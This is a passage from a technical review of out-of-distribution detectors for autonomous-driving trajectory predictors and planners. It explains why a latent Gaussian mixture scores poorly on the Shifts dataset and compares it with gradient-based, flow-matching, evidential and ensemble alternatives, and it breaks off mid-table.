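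A trajectory encoder cannot satisfy the lower bound for all possible inputs. One vehicle's positions, velocities and accelerations at 25 past moments make 150 numbers, even without neighbours or lanes, and no continuous function can map 150 independent numbers to 128 without giving some different inputs the same output. Real tracks are smooth and vary in far fewer ways, so the bound might still hold for real traffic. The bound also requires a measure of distance between scenes. If an extra parked car counted as much as a car driving against the traffic, the encoder would preserve a lot of irrelevant detail.

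The closest test on a trajectory predictor used a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, which limits weights in this way and did worse than the mixture. This is weak evidence against distance-preserving encoders, because Wiederer and colleagues do not report whether they retrained the encoder with limited weights. If they only added the Gaussian process to the existing encoder, it could not recover information that the encoder had already discarded. A full test would require retraining the encoder, and the detector would then no longer be post-hoc.

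### Too close to the centre

The mixture can also give an unusual vector a high likelihood because the vector is too close to the average. In a single 128-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, the squared distance of a random sample from the centre is a sum of 128 squared normal variables, with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16. The likelihood is highest at the centre, where the squared distance is 0, eight standard deviations below the mean. Even a squared distance below 64 occurs only about once in two million samples.

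Yet the density is highest at the centre. The score contains half the squared distance from the centre, so the centre scores 64 nats (units of natural-log likelihood) lower than a typical sample. A detector that flags only high scores would rank the centre as the most familiar vector, although practically no training vector would lie near it.

To receive a very high likelihood, a scene's feature vector would have to be near a component's mean in almost all 128 directions at once, whereas ordinary road users deviate in many small ways. A parked car on an empty street is unlikely to meet this condition, because such cars are common and the fitted components will have adapted to them. A crowded, unfamiliar junction could meet it if the encoder averages information from many neighbours, since their individual oddities may partly cancel out. An input that triggers few of the patterns the encoder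 has learnt could also meet it, because most features would stay near some neutral value. Both explanations are guesses. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images with short feature vectors passed as familiar. Wiederer and colleagues do not report how far their ID and OOD vectors lie from the component means.

The standard response is to test for typicality instead of high density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes such a test, which accepts a group of inputs if their average log-likelihood is close to the average for the whole distribution. For a single road user, the test would use the absolute difference between the new score and the mean score of familiar traffic. In the Gaussian example, ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 8 nats, so the test would easily detect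 a point at the centre. Averaging over 16 independent road users would reduce the standard deviation to 2 nats and make smaller shifts detectable, but road users in one scene are not independent.

A two-sided test could change the AUROC a lot. If half the OOD vehicles scored above every ID vehicle and the other half scored below, the ordinary AUROC would be 50% even though the two groups' scores did not overlap. The published 56.8% is compatible with a milder version of this pattern.

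Typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice, as Li and colleagues point out. Distance from the centre is only one property of a vector. A vector whose 128 coordinates all equal 1 has a squared distance of 128, so its density and typicality are both ordinary. But its coordinates average 1, which is about 11 standard deviations out, because that average has a standard deviation of only 0.09 across random samples. The centre, with an average of 0, looks normal by this measure. To choose the right property, one would have to know in advance which one unfamiliar traffic changes.

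### Gaps and irrelevant directions

A badly fitted mixture can assign high density to regions with no data. Suppose a feature takes values around −3 for half of the training vehicles and around 3 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has its peak at 0, in the middle of the gap. Its negative log-likelihood would be 2.0 for a vehicle at 0 and 2.5 for one at 3, so the vehicle unlike any in the training data would seem more familiar. With a separate component for each group, the scores would be 18.2 and 0.9. A mixture of six components may still assign high density to many such gaps in the features of several million road users.

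Li and colleagues found that a worse fit improved detection for one image classifier. They modelled the features of each ImageNet class with a Gaussian and used the same covariance matrix, estimated from the data, for every class. Then they gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which gives every direction the same variance. The model fit familiar images less and less well, but its AUROC on the OOD images rose at every step.

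In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data scores each point by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. If we move the model's mean far to the left, it fits the familiar data very badly, but points further to the right now get higher scores, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. This works only because the OOD data lie on the right. If they lay on the left, the same model would have an AUROC of 7.9%. Good detection depends on where the OOD data are, and a fit to familiar data contains no information about that.

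Having many features can make detection harder. Suppose there are 128 independent features with variance 1, and OOD vehicles differ only in the first, whose mean is 2 instead of 0. The Gaussian score on that feature alone would again give an AUROC of 85.5%. With all 128 features, the score adds up their squared deviations, and random variation in the other 127 mostly hides the difference, so the AUROC falls to about 57%. The closeness to the published 56.8% is a coincidence, but the example shows that a result this low can have an ordinary cause.

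Li and colleagues measured this effect on four ImageNet networks. They applied principal component analysis to the ID and OOD features together and kept the number of components, from 32 to 256, that gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the procedure requires the OOD data, and the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others. In traffic, the directions that help detect a new city may not help detect a driver who ignores a red light.

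Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance for image classifiers in 2021 to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions without using OOD data. It is the squared distance to the nearest class mean minus the squared distance to the centre of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute about equally to both distances, so their contributions largely cancel.

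Suppose two equally common components have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. A single Gaussian fitted to the data from both components has mean (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 10 and a vertical variance of 1.

| Point | Squared distance, nearest component | Squared distance, single Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

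The point (3, 4) is stranger than (0, 0) under the ordinary distance, but less strange under the relative distance. The vertical deviation of 4 cancels out in the relative distance. This helps if the vertical direction contains only noise, but the relative distance misses any novelty in that direction.

The corresponding score for the latent Gaussian mixture detector would be $-\log q(\mathbf{h})+\log q_0(\mathbf{h})$, where $q_0$ is one Gaussian fitted to all training vectors. It takes almost no compute, but the case for it is weaker than in image classification because the mixture components are not classes. An image classifier is trained to use the directions in feature space that separate its classes, whereas EM places components wherever they improve the likelihood. Even for images, Li and colleagues found that the relative distance helped only with the older convolutional networks.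 With vision transformers, it made little difference or made detection worse.

### How density depends on the coordinates

All these explanations assume that the density of a latent vector measures how normal the scene is. Le Lan and Dinh challenge the assumption itself. They show that a density can rank the same cases differently after a change of coordinates that loses no information. If an invertible function $f$ turns $x$ into $z=f(x)$, then

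$$p_Z(z)=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

Where $f$ stretches the space, the density falls, and where $f$ compresses it, the density rises.

For example, suppose the logarithm of speed is normally distributed, with a mean corresponding to 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 1. Under the density of speed itself, a car at 2 m/s scores 2.9 and a car at 12 m/s scores 3.4, so the faster car counts as more unusual. Under the density of the logarithm, the scores are 2.2 and 0.9, so the slower car does. The order changes even though both densities correctly describe the same cars.

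Le Lan and Dinh prove two general results. First, for any density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a continuous, invertible change of coordinates after which the density at every point equals that score. Second, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two interior points and leave the overall distribution exactly as it was. Training the encoder to produce features with a standard normal distribution would therefore not guarantee that unfamiliar scenes lie in the tails of that distribution.

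These are proofs that such coordinates exist, not that training an encoder will produce them, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design input features to defeat a detector. Linear changes are also harmless here, since they multiply the density by the same constant everywhere and do not change the ranking. A mixture with full covariance matrices can adapt to any invertible linear change, apart from small effects of its starting clusters and of the number added to each covariance diagonal. The problem comes from non-linear stretching, which is largely what a neural network does.

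The 128 coordinates of the latent space are a by-product of training for prediction. The AUROC rose to 59.3% when the encoder was retrained for a fixed variance. This may be partly because the coordinates changed, but a change in what information the encoder keeps would also explain it.

To address this, Le Lan and Dinh favour comparing two densities. Dividing the density of familiar data by the density of a background distribution cancels the stretching factor, which appears in both. However, someone must choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. For traffic, one could fit the background density to features from simulated rule-breaking or from deliberately distorted recorded tracks. The detector would then be better at finding those kinds of anomalies and possibly worse at finding others.

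### What familiar data alone can guarantee

The ratio also appears if we ask directly for the probability that a scene is OOD. Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD cases. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid\mathbf{h})}{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid\mathbf{h})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\mathrm{out}}(\mathbf{h})}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(\mathbf{h})}.$$

The mixture estimates only $p_{\mathrm{in}}$. It ranks vectors in the same order as this ratio if $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ is constant, that is, if OOD vectors are spread evenly over the region. But vectors from Tel Aviv are probably concentrated in the same places as those from Moscow. The numerator is then large where the denominator is large, and a low likelihood is weak evidence of which city a vehicle is in.

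The "wrong question" in the title of Li and colleagues' paper is whether a feature vector is far from the training vectors. Feature-based detectors measure this, but Li and colleagues argue that it differs from whether the input comes from another distribution. They think small adjustments cannot fix the mismatch, and they mention driving as a case where the out-of-distribution inputs are different every time.

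Li and colleagues made their argument for classifiers that encounter new kinds of object, and it applies only partly to a trajectory predictor. A classifier can ignore everything that does not separate its classes, but a predictor has to reproduce a path in metres, which should force its encoder to keep more of the scene. The argument does hold if the detector is meant to show whether a car is in Ann Arbor. But if it is meant to show whether the predictor is facing situations unlike its training data, distance in the predictor's own feature space may be quite relevant. Li and colleagues also say that for mild shifts, such as images from a new hospital, it may be better for a model to work despite the shift than to raise an alarm.

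Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove limits for all detectors trained only on ID data, extending their 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable under AUROC if some algorithm approaches the best AUROC its class of scoring functions allows as the amount of ID data grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, detection is not learnable for any class containing two scoring functions that rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

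Suppose half of the vehicles in Moscow are waiting and half are moving, and nothing else about them matters. In one new city every vehicle is waiting, and in another every vehicle is moving. The best detector for the first city gives waiting vehicles the higher score. Its AUROC is 75% in that city and 25% in the second, counting ties as half. The algorithm cannot determine from Moscow's training data which city it will face, so its average AUROC over the two cities can be no better than 50%.

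The example resembles the Shifts data, where the new cities may contain mostly familiar kinds of traffic in different proportions. The example depends on overlap, because the same vehicle can be ID or OOD. But Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the class of scoring functions has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) and there are enough possible inputs relative to that flexibility. They also show that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when there is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and a suitably flexible class contains a perfect score for every pair.

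Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reach a more optimistic result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the distributions. Lack of overlap alone is still not sufficient, but detection becomes learnable if the ID and OOD regions are more than a fixed distance apart, or if they do not overlap and the density of either the ID or the OOD data is sufficiently smooth. If the ID region also has a bounded size, the same amount of data is enough for all cases.

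When there is a known gap between the regions, their general procedure reduces to accepting everything within that distance of a training example and flagging the rest. The guarantee is hard to use in a latent space, because covering just two positions along each of 128 directions would require examples of 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and Shifts has fewer than six million training vehicles. Fewer examples would be needed if the features vary in only a few directions. Such a gap might separate a pickup on a tow hook from familiar traffic, provided that the encoder preserves the difference, but it probably doesn't separate an ordinary street in Ann Arbor from familiar traffic.

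These theorems rule out a detector that works for every possible shift, but a particular detector can still do very well on a particular shift, as the Gaussian detectors did with image classifiers tested on images of house numbers. The theorems therefore don't explain the 56.8%. Finding out why this detector missed so many vehicles in two cities requires examining its inputs and features.

### Telling the causes apart

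Anyone can use the published predictor to check why an unfamiliar situation receives a high likelihood. The first step is to train two non-linear classifiers to separate labelled ID and OOD traffic, one using the raw tracks and lanes and the other using only the latent features, and to test both on new drives. The labels are only for diagnosis, and the final test set should not be used for these checks. Comparing the two classifiers with the mixture would narrow down the cause, as in these invented results.

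| AUROC, raw inputs | AUROC, latent features | AUROC, mixture | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 56% | 55% | the inputs hardly differ |
| 85% | 58% | 56% | the encoder discards the difference |
| 85% | 83% | 57% | the mixture misjudges the features |

A poor result on the raw inputs could also mean that the classifier is too weak. This is less likely if the classifier has the same architecture as the scene encoder and is trained from scratch on the labels. If the result is very good, the classifier may have relied on the speed limit, so it should be trained again without that input.

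If the encoder discards the difference, one can check whether this does any harm. For each OOD vehicle with a low score, this means finding the training vehicles with the most similar latent vectors and comparing the paths they all took over the next five seconds. Similar paths indicate that the encoder has represented similar traffic similarly, but if the paths diverge, the predictor is confusing situations it should separate, and a density over its features will not reveal this.

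If the latent features do differ, several cheap tests can locate the fault in the mixture:

- For typicality, plot the scores of ID and OOD vehicles and look for an excess of OOD vehicles at the low end. Then compute the AUROC of the two-sided score.
- For gaps, draw random vectors from the mixture and train a classifier to distinguish them from real ID vectors that were not used for fitting. The easier this is, the worse the fit. The regions where it finds only artificial vectors are the gaps.
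- For irrelevant directions, compute the AUROC along each principal direction separately. A few high values among many near 50% would mean that noise is drowning the signal. The relative score may then help, and it is worth trying before anything more elaborate.
- For the coordinates, stretch each feature non-linearly, for example so that its training values follow a normal distribution, and fit the mixture again. If many vehicles change places in the ranking, the score depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

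These faults can occur together, so the results may not reveal a single cause. If the mixture fits badly, a two-sided score can also improve detection merely by compensating for the poor fit.

Altered recordings are useful because we know what has changed. In separate tests, we can take familiar scenes from Moscow and slow every vehicle by 30%, add 20 centimetres of random error to the positions, or send one car the wrong way down its lane. If the random error raises the score much more than the wrong-way car does, the detector is mainly measuring the quality of the tracking.

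## Other scores computed from the same predictor

If the mixture misses too many unfamiliar vehicles, a developer can keep the trained predictor and compute a different score from it. De Vita and colleagues computed one such score from the pretrained predictor of the 2023 study and reached an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, compared with 56.8% for the latent Gaussian mixture detector.

### Forecasting motion that has already happened

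De Vita and colleagues test the predictor on the five seconds of motion that the vehicle has already recorded when the planner needs a score. Their method forecasts the second half of this recording from the first half and compares the forecast with the recorded motion. It therefore needs no future data and avoids the late warning that comes from waiting to see what the road user does, which is the most direct way to find out that a forecast is wrong.

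On Shifts, the steps are as follows:

1. Split the 25 recorded positions of a road user into the first 12 and the last 13.
2. Stretch both halves to 25 positions by linear interpolation, because the encoder expects 25 past positions and the decoder outputs 25 future ones.
3. Run the frozen encoder on the stretched first half and the surrounding scene to get a latent vector.
4. Use a new decoder to turn this vector into a forecast of the stretched second half.

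The new decoder has the same architecture as the predictor's own decoder, so it also outputs several paths with probabilities $\pi_k$, means $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ and covariances $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k$. De Vita and colleagues train only this decoder, using familiar traffic. If $\tilde{X}_2$ is the stretched second half, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}=-\log\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde{X}_2\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}_k,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_k).$$

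Stretching lowers the apparent speed. Twelve positions cover 2.2 seconds, but the encoder treats the stretched version as 4.8 seconds of motion, so a car travelling at 50 km/h appears to travel at 23 km/h. The new decoder can learn to allow for this because its training tracks are stretched too, but the encoder was not trained on traffic slowed in this way. De Vita and colleagues describe the interpolation only for positions and do not explain how they treat velocities and accelerations, which are also inputs to this encoder.

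The OOD score is the length of a gradient:

$$S=\left\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\right\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_L$ is the vector of numbers that enters the decoder's last layer. The gradient has one entry for each of these numbers, and the entry measures how quickly the loss would change if that number changed slightly. The calculation leaves all the weights as they are.

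### Why the gradient works when the loss does not

The loss itself hardly works as a score on Shifts, though it is a more obvious choice, since it is high when the second half of the track is improbable under the forecast. De Vita and colleagues compared it with gradients taken at three places in the network. They also tried two other training tasks, reconstructing the whole track and filling in a randomly hidden half of it. The table gives the AUROCs.

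| Training task | Gradient, last layer | Gradient, latent features | Gradient, all parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the track | 50.6% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 50.0% |
| Fill in a random half | 50.5% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 49.0% |
| Forecast the second half | 71.3% | 60.2% | 58.7% | 51.0% |

(The main result is 71.0% and a plot in the same paper gives 70.9%. The differences are too small to matter.)

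De Vita and colleagues explain that the gradient captures how strongly the network's internal representation would have to change to fit the input. That may be right, but a small calculation suggests something more specific. Suppose the decoder predicts a single coordinate with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true value is $x$. Apart from a constant, the loss and its slope with respect to the mean are

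$$\mathcal{L}=\log\sigma+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a parked car, the decoder might predict a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and miss by 0.1 metres, which gives a loss of −1.8 and a gradient of magnitude 10. For a moving car, it might predict a standard deviation of 1 metre and miss by 1 metre, which gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of magnitude 1. The parked car has the larger gradient despite its lower loss. Both misses equal one standard deviation, so neither is surprising under the decoder's prediction.

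The real score combines many such slopes and passes them through the weights of the last layer, but it still depends heavily on how narrow the predicted spread is. This could legitimately help detection if the decoder is overconfident about vehicles in new cities. But it could also help only because more of those vehicles are parked or slow, which has little to do with unfamiliarity.

The comparison in the table fits this explanation. The two reconstruction methods use squared error and predict no spread, so the gradient at their output is proportional to the error. It should therefore rank vehicles in nearly the same order as the loss, and both scores were indeed close to 50%. De Vita and colleagues changed the task and the type of loss together, so we can't tell which change produced the gain. To find out, one could train the forecasting decoder with squared error, or let a reconstruction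 network predict a spread. Computing the AUROC of the predicted spread alone, and of the gradient score for moving vehicles only, would also be useful.

The choice of layer also matters a lot. At the latent features, the gradient score beats the mixture by only 3.4 points. De Vita and colleagues do not say whether they chose the last layer before or after seeing the test results, but picking the best of three similar scores would be unlikely to produce an 11-point lead.

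### What the comparison with the mixture shows

The 14-point difference is large for this benchmark. If the scores for familiar and OOD vehicles followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 71% would correspond to detecting about 19% of OOD vehicles at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with about 8% for the mixture.

But the two scores use different information, so the result does not show that gradients are better than densities. The mixture scores only the vector that the encoder computes from the complete track, while the gradient score compares a forecast with real motion that the forecaster was not given. A car that brakes for no visible reason could raise the gradient score even if its latent features look ordinary.

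The comparison would be fairer if the mixture used the same information, for instance by being fitted to $\mathbf{h}_L$ together with the error of the past forecast. This might work, because safe and colliding vehicles form clearly separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of $\mathbf{h}_L$ from one of De Vita and colleagues' simulator tests. Such plots can exaggerate the separation, but fitting a mixture to these vectors would be easy to try.

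The two AUROCs are also not strictly comparable if one is computed over road users and the other over scenes. Wiederer and colleagues score every road user. De Vita and colleagues define their score for one road user but do not specify whether they computed the AUROC over road users or scenes, and they take the mixture's AUROC unchanged from the 2023 paper.

The gradient score tests the new decoder, so a weakness that exists only in the original decoder would not affect it. It also depends on unusual behavior showing up in recent motion. It may miss a pickup that has been moving steadily behind a tow truck for five seconds, because the second half of the pickup's track might be easy to forecast from the first. The score also needs a track long enough to split, which a cyclist who came into view a second ago does not have. An alternative is to store the predictor's own forecasts and check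 them a few seconds later, as systems that monitor prediction errors over time do.

This score is also much slower to compute than the mixture's, because the stretched first half is a new input and the encoder must run a second time. In the timings of Wiederer and colleagues, the decoder takes 0.8 milliseconds, which leaves about 2 milliseconds for the encoder. Running both again would roughly double the predictor's running time, while the mixture adds less than 2%. De Vita and colleagues measured 3 to 4 milliseconds for unoptimised code with a different network, which is still short compared with a planning cycle of 100 milliseconds.

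### Missing manoeuvres and the direction of the score

De Vita and colleagues also tested the gradient score on their three Argoverse predictors, which they had trained without right turns, left turns or high speeds. As baselines, they fitted three one-class detectors to the encoder's latent features. These were kernel density estimation, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest. The support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training vectors. The isolation forest cuts the feature space at random and treats a vector as unusual if a few cuts isolate it.

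| Missing from training | Kernel density | Support vector machine | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

This comparison did not include a Gaussian mixture. The three baselines use the same kind of input as a mixture, so their results suggest that the missing turns are hard to recognise from the latent features. A mixture would still need a direct test, because one with full covariance matrices adapts to correlated features in a way that an isolation forest does not, since the forest splits on one feature at a time.

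The results for the gradient score are puzzling. On Shifts, OOD vehicles have larger gradients, as the method assumes. On Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues report that OOD gradients are often smaller than ID ones, which they call an inverted relation. If the score is the gradient's length and OOD gradients are mostly smaller, the AUROC should be below 50%, but it is above 70%.

One possible explanation is that they reversed the score for Argoverse, so that a small gradient counts as OOD, which would turn an AUROC of 28.7% into 71.3%. The paper does not give the direction for Argoverse, but it does mention that the baselines' scores in the simulator tests now point the right way after earlier inverted results. Alternatively, "often" may refer to a minority of cases, or to only one of the three predictors. Their code is public, so someone could check.

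A developer has to decide whether large or small gradients indicate unfamiliar traffic before seeing any such traffic. If large gradients indicate a new city and small ones a manoeuvre missing from the training data, a single threshold will miss one of the two. A threshold at each end could catch both, but that detector would need to be tested separately.

De Vita and colleagues suspect that unstable training on these reduced datasets caused the inversion. They also report that results on Argoverse vary noticeably between runs, but the table has only one number per test and no intervals. The Argoverse figures are therefore much weaker evidence for the gradient score than the Shifts result.

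### Warning of collisions in a simulator

In a third experiment, De Vita and colleagues tested whether the score rises before a crash. They used Highway, a simple driving simulator, and trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning for each of three tasks. They then trained a new encoder and decoder to forecast the past, using 10,000 episodes without collisions. The test set had 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, and they computed the score one second before impact.

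At intersections, the gradient score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for an isolation forest and about 65% for the reconstruction methods. At roundabouts, the gradient score reached 95.8% and the isolation forest 91.1%. In merging scenarios, every method scored at least 99%.

These results are about collision warning rather than unfamiliar traffic. The OOD label here means that the episode ends in a crash, which can happen on a road the policy has driven thousands of times. One second before impact, the vehicles may already be too close or moving abruptly. A simple baseline, such as the time to collision at current speeds, would be a useful check. The experiment also didn't use a Gaussian mixture.

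### The mixture in other groups' tests

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative outside test of the mixture. It fits detectors to the latent features of four motion planners, networks that choose the automated vehicle's own path. The data come from nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving with 73 labelled types of scenario. The more common half of the types, which make up 95% of the data, count as ID, and the rarer half, which were withheld from training, count as OOD.

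The evaluation set has 19,685 scenarios, with at most 500 of each type. Wang and colleagues ran the scenarios in three ways: replaying the recordings, simulating the planner's driving among road users who ignore it, and simulating its driving among road users who react to it. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four planners.

| Score | Replay | Others ignore the vehicle | Others react |
|---|---|---|---|
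| Mahalanobis distance | 73.4% | 74.7% | 73.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.7% | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| Latent Gaussian mixture | 74.0% | 75.5% | 75.7% |
| REDOUBT, density only | 83.2% | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| REDOUBT, complete | 85.2% | 83.0% | 82.1% |

The mixture's AUROC is far above its 56.8% on Shifts, probably mainly because the kind of shift is different. Rare scenario types, such as driving through a drop-off area, involve unusual roads or movements, while many vehicles in a new city behave like those in the old one. The networks, data and labels all differ from those of the 2023 study, so this tests the same idea but is not a replication of the Shifts result.

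The mixture's AUROC also depends on the encoder, ranging from 65.8% with one planner to 79.9% with another. Changing the planner can therefore affect the result more than replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian, which lowers the average by at most about two points.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many components their mixture has or what type of covariance it uses. For one planner in replay, the mixture and the Mahalanobis distance have the same results on both measures to two decimal places. This would happen if the mixture had a single component, but it could also be a copying error. A better-tuned mixture might do better than the one in the table.

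The paper also reports how many OOD scenarios pass as familiar when 95% of ID scenarios pass. At this threshold, the mixture catches only 20% to 24% of OOD scenarios on average, and the complete REDOUBT score catches 39% to 45%. If the mixture's ID and OOD scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, its AUROCs would imply that it catches 23% to 25%, which is close to the measured rates.

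*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) provides a second outside result, listing a baseline called lGMM with an AUROC of 0.74 on motorway data, 0.69 in mixed urban traffic and 0.62 in unstructured urban traffic. The paper's own monitor reaches 0.93, 0.89 and 0.84, but it uses the actual prediction errors, which are known only after the road users have moved. The paper describes detectors that need internal features as not directly comparable with its monitor. The baseline's results still suggest that the mixture has more trouble in complicated traffic, as does every other method in the paper's table.

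In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) also use a Gaussian mixture, but they fit it to the sizes of prediction errors, not to the predictor's features. Its two components distinguish easy stretches of driving from hard ones.

Nearest-neighbour scores did about as well as the mixture on nuPlan and need no assumption about the shape of the data. But *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that they, like kernel density estimation, need more computing resources as the number of stored vectors grows. Storing the latent vectors of all 5.6 million training vehicles in Shifts would take about 2.9 gigabytes in single precision, compared with 0.4 megabytes for the mixture's parameters.

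### A more flexible density

REDOUBT replaces the mixture with a density learnt by flow matching. The method moves points drawn from a simple density $p_0$, an equally weighted mixture of round Gaussians, until they are distributed like the latent features of familiar scenes. A neural network gives the velocity $u_t(\mathbf{z})$ of a point at position $\mathbf{z}$ and time $t$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1.

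Each training pair consists of a starting point $\mathbf{z}_0$ drawn from the simple density and a familiar latent vector $\mathbf{z}_1$. The program takes the point at a random time along the path from $\mathbf{z}_0$ to $\mathbf{z}_1$ and trains the network to output the path's velocity there. Over many pairs, the network learns an average flow that carries the simple density to the density of familiar latent vectors.

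To score a new vector $\mathbf{z}_1$, the program follows the flow backwards to its starting point $\mathbf{z}_0$ and computes

$$\log p_1(\mathbf{z}_1)=\log p_0(\mathbf{z}_0)-\int_0^1\nabla\!\cdot u_t(\mathbf{z}_t)\,dt.$$

The integral corrects for stretching. For example, a flow that doubles all distances in one dimension halves the density, and the integral is then log 2.

A flow can follow curved or irregular clouds of features that a few Gaussians describe poorly. The density-only version of REDOUBT uses a flow on the same latent features as the mixture, so comparing the two shows the effect of this extra flexibility. The flow scores about 9 points higher in replay, 3 higher when other road users ignore the vehicle and 5 higher when they react. This suggests that a better density model can help, although part of the gain may come from poor settings for the mixture, and Li and colleagues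 found a case in image classification where a worse fit improved detection. A flow also depends as much as a mixture on the arbitrary coordinates of the latent space.

The complete REDOUBT score is a weighted sum of the normalised log-likelihood and the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. A low score indicates an unfamiliar scene. Weights of 0.5 to 0.8 on the log-likelihood worked best, and adding the confidence raised the average AUROC by 1 to 5 points. The mixture's score could also include this confidence, but Wang and colleagues do not report adding it, so the density-only row is the fairer comparison.

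The flow takes more computation to train and run than the mixture. Wang and colleagues train it for 2,000 passes through the data. REDOUBT as a whole adds 3.1 to 10.8 milliseconds, depending on the planner. That is acceptable for planners that run 20 times a second, but it is at least 60 times the mixture's published 0.05 milliseconds. The hardware differs, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

REDOUBT pairs this score with a second network that estimates the risk of a collision or of leaving the road, much as Wiederer and colleagues pair the mixture with the error regression. Together, the score and the network flag 90.5% of the scenarios that Wang and colleagues count as unsafe. These include every OOD scenario, even those the planner drives without any violation. The 90.5% is also hard to judge because an alarm that was always on would flag 100%, and Wang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm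 rate for this result.

### Building the uncertainty into the forecast

The scores above leave the forecast unchanged. Evidential methods instead train the predictor to output how much evidence there is for each possible outcome. Itkina and Kochenderfer apply this approach to predictors that choose among a fixed set of outcomes, using ideas from PostNet, a method for classifiers.

PostNet converts the density of a latent vector into a number of imaginary past observations. If the vector for the van at the T-junction lies where the training data are dense, it might receive the equivalent of 100 observations: 45 for a left turn, 35 for a right turn and 20 for waiting. Adding one observation to each outcome as a neutral starting point gives probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. If the density is 100 times lower, the three outcomes share a single observation, and the probabilities become 36%, 34%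 and 30%. The forecast moves towards equal probabilities, and the small total is also a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

This has two advantages over the mixture. The planner receives a more cautious forecast without needing a rule for handling a separate alarm. Itkina and Kochenderfer also want the uncertainty to show whether the behaviour, the road or the group of road users is unfamiliar, which a single negative log-likelihood from a mixture does not do.

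An evidential predictor needs only one pass through the network and no OOD data, but it has to be trained with the evidential part included, so the method is not post-hoc. It also relies on a density over latent features, so, like the mixture, it can fail if the encoder gives different scenes similar features. Wiederer and colleagues did not include an evidential predictor among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison on Shifts.

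Ensembles can separate uncertainty due to missing knowledge from uncertainty due to there being several possible futures, without estimating a density. In *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) pool the forecasts of three predictors and compute the entropy of the pooled forecast, a measure of how spread out it is. They subtract the average entropy of the three separate forecasts to get the epistemic uncertainty, which is the part due to missing knowledge.

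For example, suppose two predictors forecast whether a van will turn left or right. If both give each direction 50%, the pooled forecast and the separate forecasts all have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference, which is the epistemic uncertainty, is 0 because the two forecasts are identical, even though the van's direction is uncertain. If one predictor gives a left turn 100% and the other gives a right turn 100%, the pooled entropy is still 1 bit but the separate entropies are 0, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit.

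On nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, the epistemic uncertainty from an ensemble of three different predictors had a correlation of 0.28 with the forecast error, and the total uncertainty had a correlation of 0.38. This again tests how well the scores find errors, not how well they recognise new places. Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may need too much memory and computation for real-time use, and they suggest training a single network to imitate it.

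### Choosing between them

For a predictor that is already trained, the gradient score is the best-supported choice if the task resembles the Shifts dataset and the system can spare a few milliseconds. It would be wise to check first, on a held-out kind of traffic, that unfamiliar cases have larger gradients. The mixture takes little enough compute to run alongside the gradient score, and a simple experiment could show whether the two flag different vehicles. For planners, the evidence for flow matching is stronger. The AUROCs in the table below come from different distribution shifts, so only results on the same dataset are comparable.

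| Method | Input to the score | Training needed | Running cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
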